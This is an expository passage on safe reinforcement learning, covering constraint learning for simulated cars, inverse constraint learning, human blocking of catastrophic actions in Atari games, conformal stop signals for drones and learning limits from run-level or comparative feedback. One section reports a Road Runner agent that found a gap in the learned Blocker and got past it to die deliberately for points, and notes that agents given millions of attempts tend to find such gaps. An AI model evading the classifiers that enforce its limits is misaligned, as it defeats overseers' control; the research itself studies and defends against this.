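People asked whether they can reach an object often say yes when it is slightly too far away. In *A methodological note on overestimates of reaching distance* (1993), the psychologist Harry Heft attributed this to the question. Someone who wants a cup of coffee sees whether it is within reach and either stretches out an arm or gets up, but when asked to state whether the cup is within reach, they may calculate the answer by comparing an estimated distance with an estimated arm length. Heft thought this calculation, rather than poor perception, caused the overestimates.

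If Heft is right, asking overseers to think over what an agent can do may produce false passes that the same people would not make while acting. More time to think would not help and might make their judgements worse, because they may stop relying on what they see. The experiments on immoral actions suggest the opposite, that more time helps, because hurried people let their values affect what they call possible. An engineer could then get better answers by having overseers judge reach during a task, for example by steering a robot to where it can pick up a cup.

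Other evidence does not show that looking is generally better than calculating. In an experiment by Weidensager and colleagues, people judged distances through a robot's camera. They did worse when they drove the robot to a given distance than when they stated the distance in metres, although driving is closer to ordinary action. The experiment tested judgments of distance, not reach, and the camera may have misled people more when they relied on what they saw.

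People may also overestimate their reach for a simpler reason. They usually lean forward to pick something up, so when asked how far they can reach while sitting upright, they may think of how far they normally reach. In that case they have misunderstood which action the question covers, and clearer instructions could correct this.

Heft's account is also about people's own arms, which they have used all their lives. An overseer has no such experience with a robot's arm, so calculation may be the best method available. If the arm extends 80 cm from its mount and the cup is 90 cm away, comparing the two numbers is more reliable than glancing at the scene.

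## Driving rules learned as limits or as rewards

Even if overseers judge danger and usefulness separately, engineers can mix the two again in training by subtracting a penalty for danger from the agent's reward. Alternatively, they can keep danger as a separate limit. Both methods can produce the same behaviour on the original task, but they produce different behaviour when the agent gets a new goal, a new road or a new body.

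Researchers have often studied this with simulated cars. It is easy to state where a car should go and how soon, but much harder to define decent driving.

### Finding the best controller within an unknown limit

Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, imagine a manufacturer choosing among ready-made controllers for a car. The manufacturer can calculate how quickly each one reaches its destination. Finding out whether it also drives safely and comfortably takes feedback from drivers and passengers, which is expensive. A list of numbers x describes each controller, including for example how often it speeds and how close it comes to other cars. The task is to

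maximise θᵀx subject to φᵀx ≤ τ.

θ and φ are lists of weights. θᵀx means multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding up the results, which gives the controller's reward. In the same way, φᵀx gives its cost, and τ is the limit. The manufacturer knows θ but not φ or τ, and learns about them by asking about one controller at a time. Each answer is the controller's cost plus random noise.

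Lindner and colleagues propose an algorithm, adaptive constraint learning, that measures each controller's cost only as precisely as it needs to find the best safe controller. After each round of answers, it calculates a range that very probably contains the cost of each controller. It stops asking about a controller if the whole range is below the limit, which makes the controller safe, or above the limit, which makes it unsafe. It also stops if the controller has a lower reward than the best one already known to be safe. It then picks the questions that most reduce the uncertainty about the remaining controllers. When none remain, it returns the best controller known to be safe.

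Suppose the cost limit is 1. One controller has a reward of 5 and a cost between 0.2 and 0.6, a second has a reward of 7 and a cost between 0.8 and 1.3, and a third has a reward of 9 and a cost between 1.4 and 1.9. Only the second needs more questions. A fourth controller with a reward of 4 needs none, whatever its cost, because the manufacturer already knows that the first is safe and has a higher reward.

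The questions that remain tend to concern controllers near the limit, and these take the most answers to settle. If single answers have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n answers has a standard error of σ/√n. To tell which side of the limit a cost is on, this error has to be well below the gap Δ between the cost and the limit. Asking for a gap of at least two standard errors gives

n ≥ 4σ²/Δ².

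Lindner and colleagues prove that, for any method, the number of answers needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of answers. This applies only to controllers that earn at least as much as the best safe one.

The driving experiment used yes-or-no answers. Costs were rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, with the limit at 0, and a program answered "unsafe" with probability (1 + c)/2 for a controller with cost c. It would call a controller slightly over the limit, at 0.1, unsafe 55 per cent of the time. Scoring the answers as 1 and −1 makes σ about 1, so it takes about 400 answers to tell which side of the limit a controller is on when its cost is 0.1 away, and about 40,000 when its cost is 0.01 away.

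The algorithm needed about 100,000 answers to guarantee a correct result. When the researchers used narrower ranges than their theory supports, it still found the right controller with about 1,000 answers. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about seven 40-hour weeks to give 100,000 answers and less than three hours to give 1,000.

However, a program gave all of these answers, not people. The program's errors cancel out over many questions, but a shared bias like the rescue-robot operators' would not, so the algorithm would become confident in the wrong limit.

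The algorithm also has to try unsafe controllers, which does no harm in a simulation. Lindner and colleagues compared it with a method that, after a random start, asks only about controllers already known to be safe. That method needed far more answers on a simple problem and got stuck on all the others.

### A new goal and a blocked road

The simulated car drove on a three-lane highway for 20 time steps, with another car nearby. Its goal was to keep to a target speed. The weights in the cost were 0.8 for getting too close to the other car, 0.5 for driving backwards, 0.3 for leaving the street, 0.3 for speeding and 0.05 for straying from the lane. The total cost was limited to 1, so the car could commit some offences and stay within the limit. For example, speeding for three time steps adds only 0.9.

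Lindner and colleagues then compared two ways of using this cost. One car maximised its reward minus λ times the cost, where the fixed number λ sets the size of the penalty. The other maximised its reward while keeping the cost within the limit. The researchers first planned for the original road, then changed the goal to pulling over to the right. In another version, they kept the original goal but blocked the road with three vehicles.

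The penalty that suited the original road failed in both scenarios. It was too strong to let the car pull over in one, and too weak to stop it from trying to drive through the blockade to keep up its speed in the other. With the limit, the car pulled over safely in the first case and stopped before the blockade in the second, without any adjustment. The penalty needed a different λ in each scenario. Even with the smallest λ that kept it within the limit, the car earned less reward than it did with the limit itself.

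An example with invented numbers shows how one penalty can be both too strong and too weak. Suppose the penalty is λ times the cost, and λ is 10. Pulling over has a cost of 0.6 and earns 4 more than staying in the lane. The limit of 1 permits this, but the penalty is 6, so the car stays in its lane. Squeezing through the blockade has a cost of 2 and earns 25 more than stopping. The limit forbids this, but the penalty is only 20, so the car does it. No single λ produces the right behavior in both cases, because pulling over requires a λ below 6.7 and stopping at the blockade requires one above 12.5.

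The penalty causes a false block in the first case and a false pass in the second, although the cost is exactly right in both. Engineers also often use a multiplier like λ to enforce a limit, but they let the training procedure find a new value for each task.

This comparison used the true cost function rather than one learned from answers, so it shows that a limit is a better way to store this knowledge. It doesn't show that overseers describe limits more accurately than preferences. The car also had the same steering, engine and brakes in all three scenarios.

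### Why one penalty may not serve two tasks

Better tuning can't always solve the problem. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that there may be no single penalty that produces the best safe behaviour in both of two tasks, even when engineers know both rewards.

Suppose a car may use the fast lane at most half the time. In one task the fast lane earns 1 more reward than the slow lane, and in another it earns 2 more. In both tasks, the best permitted behaviour is to spend half the time in the fast lane. A car with a penalty for using the fast lane, instead of a limit, will split its time only if the penalty makes the two lanes equally good. That takes a penalty of 1 in the first task and 2 in the second, so no single penalty works for both.

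Even the right penalty does not guarantee that the car keeps to the limit, because if the lanes are equally good, the car loses nothing by using the fast lane all the time. This illustrates another result the paper proves, about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. For some problems, every reward it could infer from a perfectly safe expert also makes some unsafe behaviour optimal.

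Their alternative infers limits from several safe drivers without knowing what each driver wanted. It assumes the cost is a weighted sum of measured features, as in the 2022 experiment. A mixture of two safe behaviours is then also safe, because its average cost lies between theirs. Suppose one driver averages 10 km/h over the speed limit but never gets close to other cars, while another never speeds but gets close four times an hour. The agent may then average 5 km/h over the limit and get close twice an hour. It may not combine 10 km/h over the limit with four close approaches an hour, because nobody has shown this is safe.

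The set of all such mixtures is the largest that engineers can trust without further assumptions, because any behaviour outside it would break some possible limit that all the drivers respected. If the drivers were safe and the measurements are exact, the method never passes an unsafe behaviour, but with few drivers it blocks many safe ones.

The researchers tested the method at a simulated junction. The agent learned its limits from cars that turned left or right and then had to drive straight on. In another test, it learned among very defensive drivers and then had to drive among very aggressive ones. It stayed within the limits in both tests and earned a high reward once it had about 200 demonstrations. When the planner couldn't find any behaviour in the safe set, the car stood still before the junction.

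Cars that learned a reward from the same demonstrations usually avoided crashes, but they exceeded the speed limit and drove too close to other cars. These violations became much more frequent when the goal changed, probably because the size of the penalty no longer suited the task. A program generated all the demonstrations and kept them within the limits. Real drivers sometimes tailgate, and the method would infer from their driving that tailgating is safe.

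Engineers can still use a penalty to learn a limit. Learning limits from an expert usually involves three nested searches, for the agent's behaviour, the cost function and the multiplier λ. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the search for λ is unnecessary if the cost function can be scaled freely, so that whenever c is a candidate, 5c is too. Multiplying the cost by 5 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 5. Engineers then only have to infer a reward, part of which they already know.

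The tests used five simulated bodies, including a walking "ant" and a pendulum that has to stay upright. Most of the limits were on how far the body could move in one direction. Overall, the simpler method matched or beat the older one, though results varied a lot between runs.

The learned cost can carry over to a new task, but a fixed penalty still can't, because the method determines the cost function only up to a multiple. Hugessen and colleagues point out that engineers have to find a new multiplier for each new task to set the cost's weight relative to the reward. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Building the limits into the reward takes fewer samples, but the resulting behaviour may be unsafe in a new environment. Transferring the limits themselves reduces this risk.

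### Which limits safe demonstrations reveal

Inferring limits from an expert's behaviour is called inverse constraint learning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with an agent looking for the shortest path across a grid. At first the agent has no limits and plans to go straight to the goal, but the expert takes a detour. The agent infers that the part of the direct path the expert avoided is forbidden, then plans a new path. It repeats this until its path matches the expert's.

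Inferring limits from an expert's behavior depends on knowing what the expert wanted, because an expert might take the same detour to enjoy the view or to avoid a swamp. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known and infer only the limits.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the learned constraint describes a backward reachable tube, rather than the failure set that engineers usually expect. In the paper's example, a driver crosses a forest without hitting any trees, and each moment of the drive is described by a state, such as the car's position, heading and speed. The failure set contains the states in which the car has already failed, for example because it is touching a tree. The backward reachable tube contains all the states from which no steering or braking can guarantee that the car avoids failure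 under the worst possible wind and friction.

The failure set depends only on where the trees are, while the tube also depends on the car. A car about to hit a tree at high speed is in the tube well before the collision.

Their first result, Lemma 4.1, is that instructing a driver to avoid the failure set permits exactly the same drives as instructing them to avoid the whole tube. A driver who never hits a tree can never have been in a state from which hitting one was inevitable. Conversely, a driver who avoids every doomed state also avoids the trees, since a car that has already hit a tree counts as doomed. Even unlimited safe demonstrations therefore couldn't show which instruction the driver was following.

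Inverse constraint learning resolves this ambiguity in favour of the tube. The method compares how often the expert and an unrestricted agent visit each state. If ρ_A(s) and ρ_E(s) are the frequencies with which the agent and the expert visit state s, the learned cost is

c(s) = log(ρ_A(s)/ρ_E(s)).

The method assigns an infinite penalty to any state that the agent visits and the expert never does. A safe expert never enters the tube, so the method forbids the whole tube and not just the trees.

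The proof assumes that the expert visits all other states at least occasionally. Real drivers don't, because they also keep a safety margin. If every driver starts braking 15 m earlier than necessary, the method will forbid those 15 m as well. It then learns something closer to a permission judgement than a capability judgement.

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated cars that had to pass a round obstacle. The agile car could adjust its speed and rate of turning about twice as much as the sluggish one. For each car, they calculated the true tube and then ran inverse constraint learning on about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. The learned regions resembled the calculated tubes. The forbidden region was little more than the obstacle itself for the agile car, but larger for the sluggish one. They attributed the remaining errors to states that too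 few demonstrations covered.

Earlier experiments often used agile bodies, which can turn away or stop almost instantly, so the tube and the failure set are nearly the same. This may explain why engineers mistook the learned limits for the failures themselves.

### Two cars with different brakes

A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of

v²/(2b)

to stop. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 400/16 = 25 m, and one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 400/8 = 50 m. Suppose both are heading for a tree 30 m away and can't steer around it. The car with strong brakes can still stop with 5 m to spare. The car with weak brakes will hit the tree whatever it does.

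An engineer who infers limits from the car with strong brakes may learn that it is acceptable to be 30 m from a tree at 20 m/s. If the car with weak brakes checks only whether its present state is allowed, it will obey the learned limit and drive on until it is 25 m away, when it is already too late to stop. It then brakes as hard as it can and hits the tree at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

The same limit does no harm if the car with weak brakes plans ahead. It treats the other car's doomed states as forbidden and works out how to avoid them with its own brakes. It correctly finds that it must start braking 50 m from the tree.

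Qadri and colleagues also reach their conclusions about transfer by reasoning about planners that know their own dynamics, without running a transfer experiment. They conclude that limits from a very agile vehicle still work for a less agile one, but that limits from a sluggish vehicle make an agile one too cautious. In the example, the car with strong brakes would have to start slowing down at 50 m although 25 m is enough.

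They also say that limits from a moderately agile vehicle make a sluggish one too cautious, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. They assume that every state that dooms the more agile vehicle also dooms the less agile one. The sluggish vehicle already has to avoid those states, so forbidding them doesn't restrict it any further. The car with weak brakes starts braking at 50 m whether it plans to avoid the tree or the other car's doomed states.

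These results are consistent with the highway experiment, in which the limits held when the goal and the road changed. The car stayed the same, so the experiment didn't test whether limits carry over to another body. The limits also applied mostly to outcomes, such as leaving the street or driving backwards, and the planner used the car's dynamics to work out how to avoid them. With weaker brakes, the planner could have kept to the same limits by braking earlier.

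Limits on outcomes can transfer to a new body, as long as the agent plans with its own abilities. Limits that keep a body in states it can recover from depend on a judgement of what that body can do, so they don't transfer safely if the agent only checks them one state at a time.

Some direct evidence suggests that limits on outcomes still work when the effects of actions change. In a grid experiment in their 2023 paper, Lindner and colleagues limited how often an agent could enter certain cells. One move in five was random while the agent learned these limits, but every move went as intended in the test. The learned limits still kept the agent safe, while an agent that copied the demonstrators' behaviour broke the limits.

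*ILCL* (2025) reports a similar result for limits written as logical rules about the order of events. The agents broke the learned rules in 7.8 per cent of cases on average after moving to new environments. In one task, a robot learned to keep stable contact with a surface, and the researchers varied the slope of the hole it was working on. Keeping contact is an outcome, so the rule applies at any slope, even though the robot must move differently to follow it.

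But many ordinary rules mix the two kinds of limit. "Don't get too close to other cars" is partly a rule about outcomes, but the safe distance also depends on the car's brakes. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a highway, where a short gap is acceptable in slow, dense traffic but dangerous at high speed in bad weather. A 20 m gap that passengers found comfortable in one car may be too short in a heavier one.

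An engineer can partly avoid this by asking overseers about outcomes and measuring the brakes separately. Overseers know that the car must not touch a tree or a pedestrian, and that holds for every car. If they instead mark moments of a drive as safe or unsafe, they have to judge whether this car could still stop, so their labels apply only to cars that brake at least as well.

Another option is to collect demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a limit from each and forbidding only the states that all the limits forbid. This is meant to exclude states from which only some of the vehicles will inevitably fail, leaving the actual failures. With the two cars in the example, the result is a stopping distance of 25 m, the limit for the car with better brakes. Adding a car that brakes at 80 m/s² would reduce it to 2.5 m. If the vehicles differ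 only in how agile they are, the combined limit is therefore only as good as the most agile vehicle's, and it is safe to use only in an agent that plans ahead.

### Rewards learned from several sets of dynamics

Inferred rewards also depend on what the expert was able to do. Someone who can't reach the top shelf never shows whether they want what is on it. So different rewards can explain that person's behaviour equally well but lead to different behaviour in someone taller.

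Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this ambiguity by choosing the dynamics under which the expert acts. Dynamics are the rules that determine what each action leads to, such as the friction of an object or the position of walls. Earlier work had shown that watching an expert under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. Villin and colleagues study which dynamics to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain.

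The method first uses each available set of dynamics in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for behaviour elsewhere. This resembles adaptive constraint learning, which also limits its queries to those that could change the final choice.

In one experiment, the expert moved through mazes of 49 cells and earned rewards for reaching and waiting in one of three goal cells. The learner could choose from 100 mazes. A version without the initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to match the accuracy of going through the mazes in turn with 100 demonstrations. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes were useful because the simulated expert wandered evenly, which showed that no cell it could reach was better than another.

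The researchers also tested the learned rewards on 1,000 sets of dynamics that the learner had never seen, measuring how much reward an agent lost in the worst case because it had learned the wrong reward. After 100 demonstrations on a varied collection of dynamics, this loss was 0.126 when the learner actively chose among the dynamics from the start, 0.196 when it took them in turn, and 0.244 when it used only one set.

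Some of this loss would remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner collected. Villin and colleagues prove that more demonstrations shrink the error from having too few, but don't remove the bias from whatever none of the available dynamics can reveal. If no expert in the collection can reach the top shelf, more demonstrations won't show what the top shelf is worth. The experiments used only small environments that a computer can solve exactly, with a simulated expert whose degree of randomness the learner knew.

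*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) uses neural networks to learn separate descriptions of the dynamics and the goal, so an agent can combine a familiar goal with a familiar body even if it has never seen the two together. In simulated control and robotics tasks, it transferred rewards better than earlier methods, with only limited supervision in the new combination.

A transferred reward still doesn't contain a limit. Villin and colleagues measure transfer by the reward that the agent loses, and this loss can be small even when the agent commits a serious violation. If hitting a cyclist carries a penalty of 100 and happens once in 10,000 drives, an agent trained on a reward that leaves out cyclists loses only 0.01 per drive on average.

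## People who stop or flag a learning agent

Engineers who infer limits from demonstrations need experts who can already do the task safely. An overseer who can't do the task may still see that an agent is about to make a serious mistake. The overseer can let the agent act and, when necessary, block an action, end the attempt or mark it afterwards as unacceptable.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

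An agent that learns by trial and error normally finds out that an action is disastrous by trying it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether a person could prevent every disaster from the start of training. Two of the researchers acted as overseers while agents learned to play three Atari games.

At each step, the overseer saw the screen and the action that the agent had chosen. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its reward. "Catastrophic" meant unacceptable under any circumstances, even for a beginner. A car that is learning to drive may go slowly, but it may never hit a pedestrian. The overseers therefore judged only whether an action was permissible, not how good a move it was.

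The computer stored every screen and action, with a label for whether the overseer had blocked the action. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to predict these labels. The Blocker then replaced the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours of training. The researchers had slowed the games down for the overseer, but the Blocker could work at full speed. They gave it a low threshold for blocking because they preferred wrongly blocking an action to wrongly allowing one.

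| Game | Catastrophe | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | About 1 per 10,000 frames |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner they lost about 50 lives per 10,000 frames, 50 times the rate with blocking.

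The researchers chose catastrophes that an overseer could avert at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up, so the overseers didn't have to be good at the games. Preventing the agent from losing a point in Pong would have been much harder, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames before the miss. The overseer would have had to recognise the moment after which the paddle could no longer reach the ball.

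Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but could still cause it. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, this was because an agent that avoids the forbidden zone no longer receives penalties for entering it, and gradually forgets to avoid it as its network keeps changing. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten, so the Blocker has to stay on as long as such an agent is learning.

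The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents without retraining, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. This transfer was easy because the zone is a fixed part of the screen and every agent moves the same paddle.

### An agent that found a gap

In Road Runner, the player collects birdseed while running from a coyote. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, and an agent that hasn't mastered the second level can earn more points this way. The agent therefore had a reason to die, which was the catastrophe the overseer was trying to prevent.

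An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker did not block this, presumably because the corner looked unlike the scenes in its training data. The death rate rose almost to the level seen without oversight.

The robot rewarded for height fell in a similar way, because training led it to the one range of ledges where the labels were wrong. If an agent has a reason to cross a limit and gets millions of attempts, it will probably find any gap in the classifier that enforces the limit.

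The researchers then looked through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. After retraining, the death rate fell from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames. At least part of the problem therefore came from the overseers' mistakes.

They could find these mistakes because anyone can see when the agent dies. Overseers get hardly any evidence of the opposite mistake, which is blocking a safe action. If an overseer wrongly believes that a jump is fatal and blocks it every time, nobody sees that the agent would have survived, and the Blocker learns to block the jump too.

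### The cost of watching for rare events

Saunders and colleagues estimated the time that a person has to spend watching as

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time the person needs for each observation, N is the number of example catastrophes the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which gives about 4.4 hours of the person's time.

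This took the overseers little time because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such a cautious agent would have taken the overseers about 110 days without a break, or 67 working weeks of 40 hours. Doubling the time between attempted catastrophes doubles the human time needed, so a careful agent takes longer to oversee than a reckless one.

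Some catastrophes are also rare because the agent takes a long time to reach them. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off a ledge. Agents at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and the researchers estimated that watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

Delay is another problem, because a person can't block an action that is over before they react. Blocking therefore doesn't work for fast tasks that nobody can slow down. Saunders and colleagues suggested ways to reduce the time overseers must spend, including agents that seek out catastrophes early on, perhaps in simulation, and systems that call the overseer only when danger is near. They also suggested asking overseers to explain what made an action catastrophic. Later researchers have tried versions of all these ideas.

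### Stop signals with a guaranteed detection rate

An overseer who watches a simulation doesn't have to react in time to prevent an accident. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for drones in which the overseer ends a flight when it becomes unsafe but doesn't have to suggest a better action. Engineers can later move the stopping point back a few moments.

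The computer records the drone's state at each stop, such as its position, angle and speed. During later flights, it gives a warning whenever the drone's state comes within a distance r of any recorded stop. The overseer's stops also determine r. For each of the N stops, the computer measures the distance to the most similar other stop. It sorts these distances and sets r to the k-th smallest, where

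k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

and ε is the share of unsafe flights that the engineers are willing to miss.

Suppose there are 25 stops and ε is 20 per cent. Then k is 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, rounded up to 21. If the next flight that the overseer would stop comes from the same source as the first 25, its stop is equally likely to hold any of the 26 places when all the stops are ranked by distance to their nearest neighbour. It therefore has at least a 21 in 26 chance (81 per cent) of falling within r of an earlier stop. This kind of argument, called conformal prediction, works however the stops are distributed, and even if distance is a poor measure of danger.

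A poor measure produces false alarms instead, which the guarantee does not limit. A system that warned constantly would still meet the guarantee, because it would never miss an unsafe flight. To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues also measure how close the drone is to states from safe flights, and subtract that distance from its distance to the nearest stop. The detection rate is an average over all the sets of stops the overseer might have produced, so a system built from one unlucky set can miss more unsafe flights.

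The method needs few examples, but their number limits how low a miss rate it can guarantee. With 25 stops, the lowest possible ε is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent. Guaranteeing a miss rate of no more than 1 per cent takes 99 stops. If only one flight in a hundred becomes unsafe, the overseer has to watch about 9,900 flights to collect that many.

In an experiment, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 in which the drone seemed unlikely to get through. The system learned to recognise such moments from the drone's camera images. Over 20 random divisions of the flights into training and test sets, it missed no more than the promised share on average. This test measured whether the system's judgements matched the researcher's on new flights, not whether the researcher was right about which drones would miss the gate.

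In another experiment, a program supplied the labels by stopping each simulated flight when the drone hit an obstacle, which happened in 52 per cent of flights. Feldman and colleagues then had the drone switch to following an earlier safe flight whenever its planned path led to a warning. In a test of 50 flights, this reduced the collision rate to 14 per cent.

Telling the drone to stay out of the flagged region worked less well, with collisions in 32 per cent of flights. The drone took different paths and often hit the corners of obstacles. A drone that stays out of the flagged region can crash only outside it, where the system gives no warning. The guarantee applies to the drone's original behaviour, which the new rule changes.

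For the final test, one researcher watched another 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 because the drone passed too close above a table, tried to go under it, flew through a ladder or came too near a gate. The researchers set ε to 9.6 per cent because 52 per cent of flights were unsafe, and missing 9.6 per cent of those would leave about 5 per cent of all flights unsafe. They then flew a real drone 30 times. It stayed higher above the table and no longer flew through the ladder.

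The researcher judged what counted as "too close", and the guarantee depends on that judgement. A 90 per cent detection rate means that the system warns during at least 90 per cent of the flights that this person would have stopped. If an overseer wrongly believes that the drone fits under the table and lets it try, the system will learn not to warn there, and it will learn to warn about safe flights if the overseer stops them.

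Two overseers may also disagree. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate flagged region from each person's stops and checking how many of the other person's stops it contains. If each region contains as many as it should, engineers can combine the data. Otherwise the system can give a warning whenever either region would trigger one. With the parents at the ramp, this rule would always enforce the stricter parent's limit.

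The system can also miss kinds of failure that the overseer never saw. When the researchers collected stops only from flights that started in one half of a room, the system missed more failures as more of the test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the training flights started there, the miss rate stayed near the promised 5 per cent.

### One verdict on a whole run

Sometimes an overseer can say that a run was unacceptable but can't say when it went wrong. For example, a passenger may feel that a car spent too much time outside its lane, even though it had a reason to leave the lane each time, such as avoiding a pothole. The agent then has to work out which of its actions led to the complaint.

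Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, train a network that goes through a run step by step and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. Multiplying the factors gives the probability that the whole run is acceptable:

P(acceptable) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

During training, the network adjusts the factors until the products match the overseer's verdicts as closely as possible. A step that is equally common in accepted and rejected runs gets a factor near 1, because a lower factor would make the network reject runs that the overseer accepted. A step that occurs mainly in rejected runs gets a low factor. Since no factor can be above 1, good behaviour later in the run can't make up for an earlier violation.

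A step with factor p has a cost of −log p. Because the factors multiply, the costs add, so engineers can use them in an ordinary constraint. Suppose a run has three steps with factors of 0.99, 0.60 and 0.98. Their product is 0.58, and their costs are 0.01, 0.51 and 0.02, so the second step accounts for nearly all of the total. If the engineers want at least 90 per cent of runs to be acceptable, they limit the average total cost to −log 0.9, which is about 0.105.

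This limit is slightly too strict. If half the runs have a 100 per cent chance of being acceptable and the other half have an 80 per cent chance, the average chance is exactly 90 per cent. But the average cost is 0.112, so the agent still has to become a little more careful.

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk quickly without going over a speed limit too often. A program labelled a run acceptable if its total cost was no more than 25, but the agent knew neither this limit nor how the program calculated costs. After about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs per task, the average cost was below 25 in every task. A simpler method, which tried to estimate the limit and the cost of each step directly, exceeded 25 in seven tasks.

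However, the program in these tests checked every 20 steps (every 5 in some shorter tasks) whether the run had already broken the limit, which adds up to 50 labels in a run of 1,000 steps. With a single label at the end of each run, the average cost exceeded 25 in two of four tasks even after 5,000 labelled runs, reaching 51 in one. With the more frequent labels, 1,000 runs were enough to keep it below 25 in all four. Knowing roughly when a run went wrong evidently helps a lot, and an overseer who stops the run provides this information without extra work.

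TraCeS also reduces the overseer's work by requesting labels for the runs where its estimate of total cost is least certain. With 1,000 labelled runs per task, agents stayed below the limit in all 12 tasks, but they exceeded it in two when the researchers chose the runs at random.

In the only experiment with a human judge, a person watched a simulated two-legged "cheetah" and marked whether it fell over within 150 steps. The researchers trained three agents with each method, using 100 labelled runs per agent, and scored them by the same kind of judgement. Agents trained with TraCeS stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs, compared with 15 and 10 for two other methods. The difference between 20 and 15 could easily be due to chance. Falls are easy to see, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can consistently apply a vaguer limit, such as how much time a car may spend outside its lane.

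Another experiment shows what would happen if the overseer's limit were too loose. When the researchers raised the program's limit from 25 to 50 in four tasks, the agents' average costs rose to between 39 and 50. This is the intended result if 50 is the right limit, but if the right limit is 25, all four agents are unsafe and no one could tell from the labels.

Random mistakes did less damage at low rates. When the researchers reversed 10 per cent of the labels, the average cost stayed below 25 in three of the same four tasks. When they reversed 20 per cent, it stayed below 25 in only one.

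TraCeS doesn't prevent violations during training. The agent has to complete unacceptable runs before anyone can reject them, so engineers need a simulator or a task where failures do little harm.

### Limits learned from comparisons

Overseers can also help set a limit by comparing runs. In Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, the overseer says which of two runs is safer and labels each run as safe or unsafe. A cost model can match all these answers and still underestimate the average cost, as in the example of the four robot runs with costs of 2, 4, 6 and 48.

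The way the standard model learns explains why. Suppose it gives an unsafe run an estimated cost of c, with the limit at 0. Each training step then pushes c upwards with a strength of

σ(−c) = 1/(1 + e^c).

This is 0.5 when c is 0, but only 0.05 when c is 3 and 0.002 when c is 6. Once the model gives a high probability that a run is unsafe, further training barely raises the run's estimated cost, whether the robot bumped into one obstacle or thirty. Comparisons have the same weakness. When the estimated costs of two runs differ by 3, the model already gives the right answer a probability of 95 per cent, so training on that comparison changes little. The estimated costs of rare runs with enormous costs therefore end up too close to those of ordinary unsafe runs.

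Li and colleagues add a "dead zone", an extra distance δ beyond the line, which changes the strength of the push to σ(δ − c). With δ at 1 and c at 3, the strength is 0.12, about two and a half times what it was before. They prove that every unsafe run then gets a higher estimated cost at each stage of training than it would without the dead zone.

But the dead zone raises the cost of both a light bump and a long series of crashes. Safe-or-unsafe labels don't show which unsafe runs were worst, so the comparisons still have to provide that information.

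The researchers choose an initial δ and adjust it during training until the share of runs the model classifies as unsafe matches the overseer's. This can't detect every underestimate. In the example with four runs, one run is over the limit according to both the true costs and the model's estimates. The shares already match, so δ would stay the same even though the estimated average is far too low.

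The dead zone nevertheless worked well in simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal, push a box or press a button without hitting obstacles. The table shows the average true cost after training. The third column is for the method from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, and the last is for an agent trained on the true costs.

| Task and limit | Standard model | With dead zone | Safety through feedback | True costs |
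|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 8.2 | 20.7 |
| Push, 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 20.1 | 36.2 |
| Button, 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 4.3 | 38.3 |

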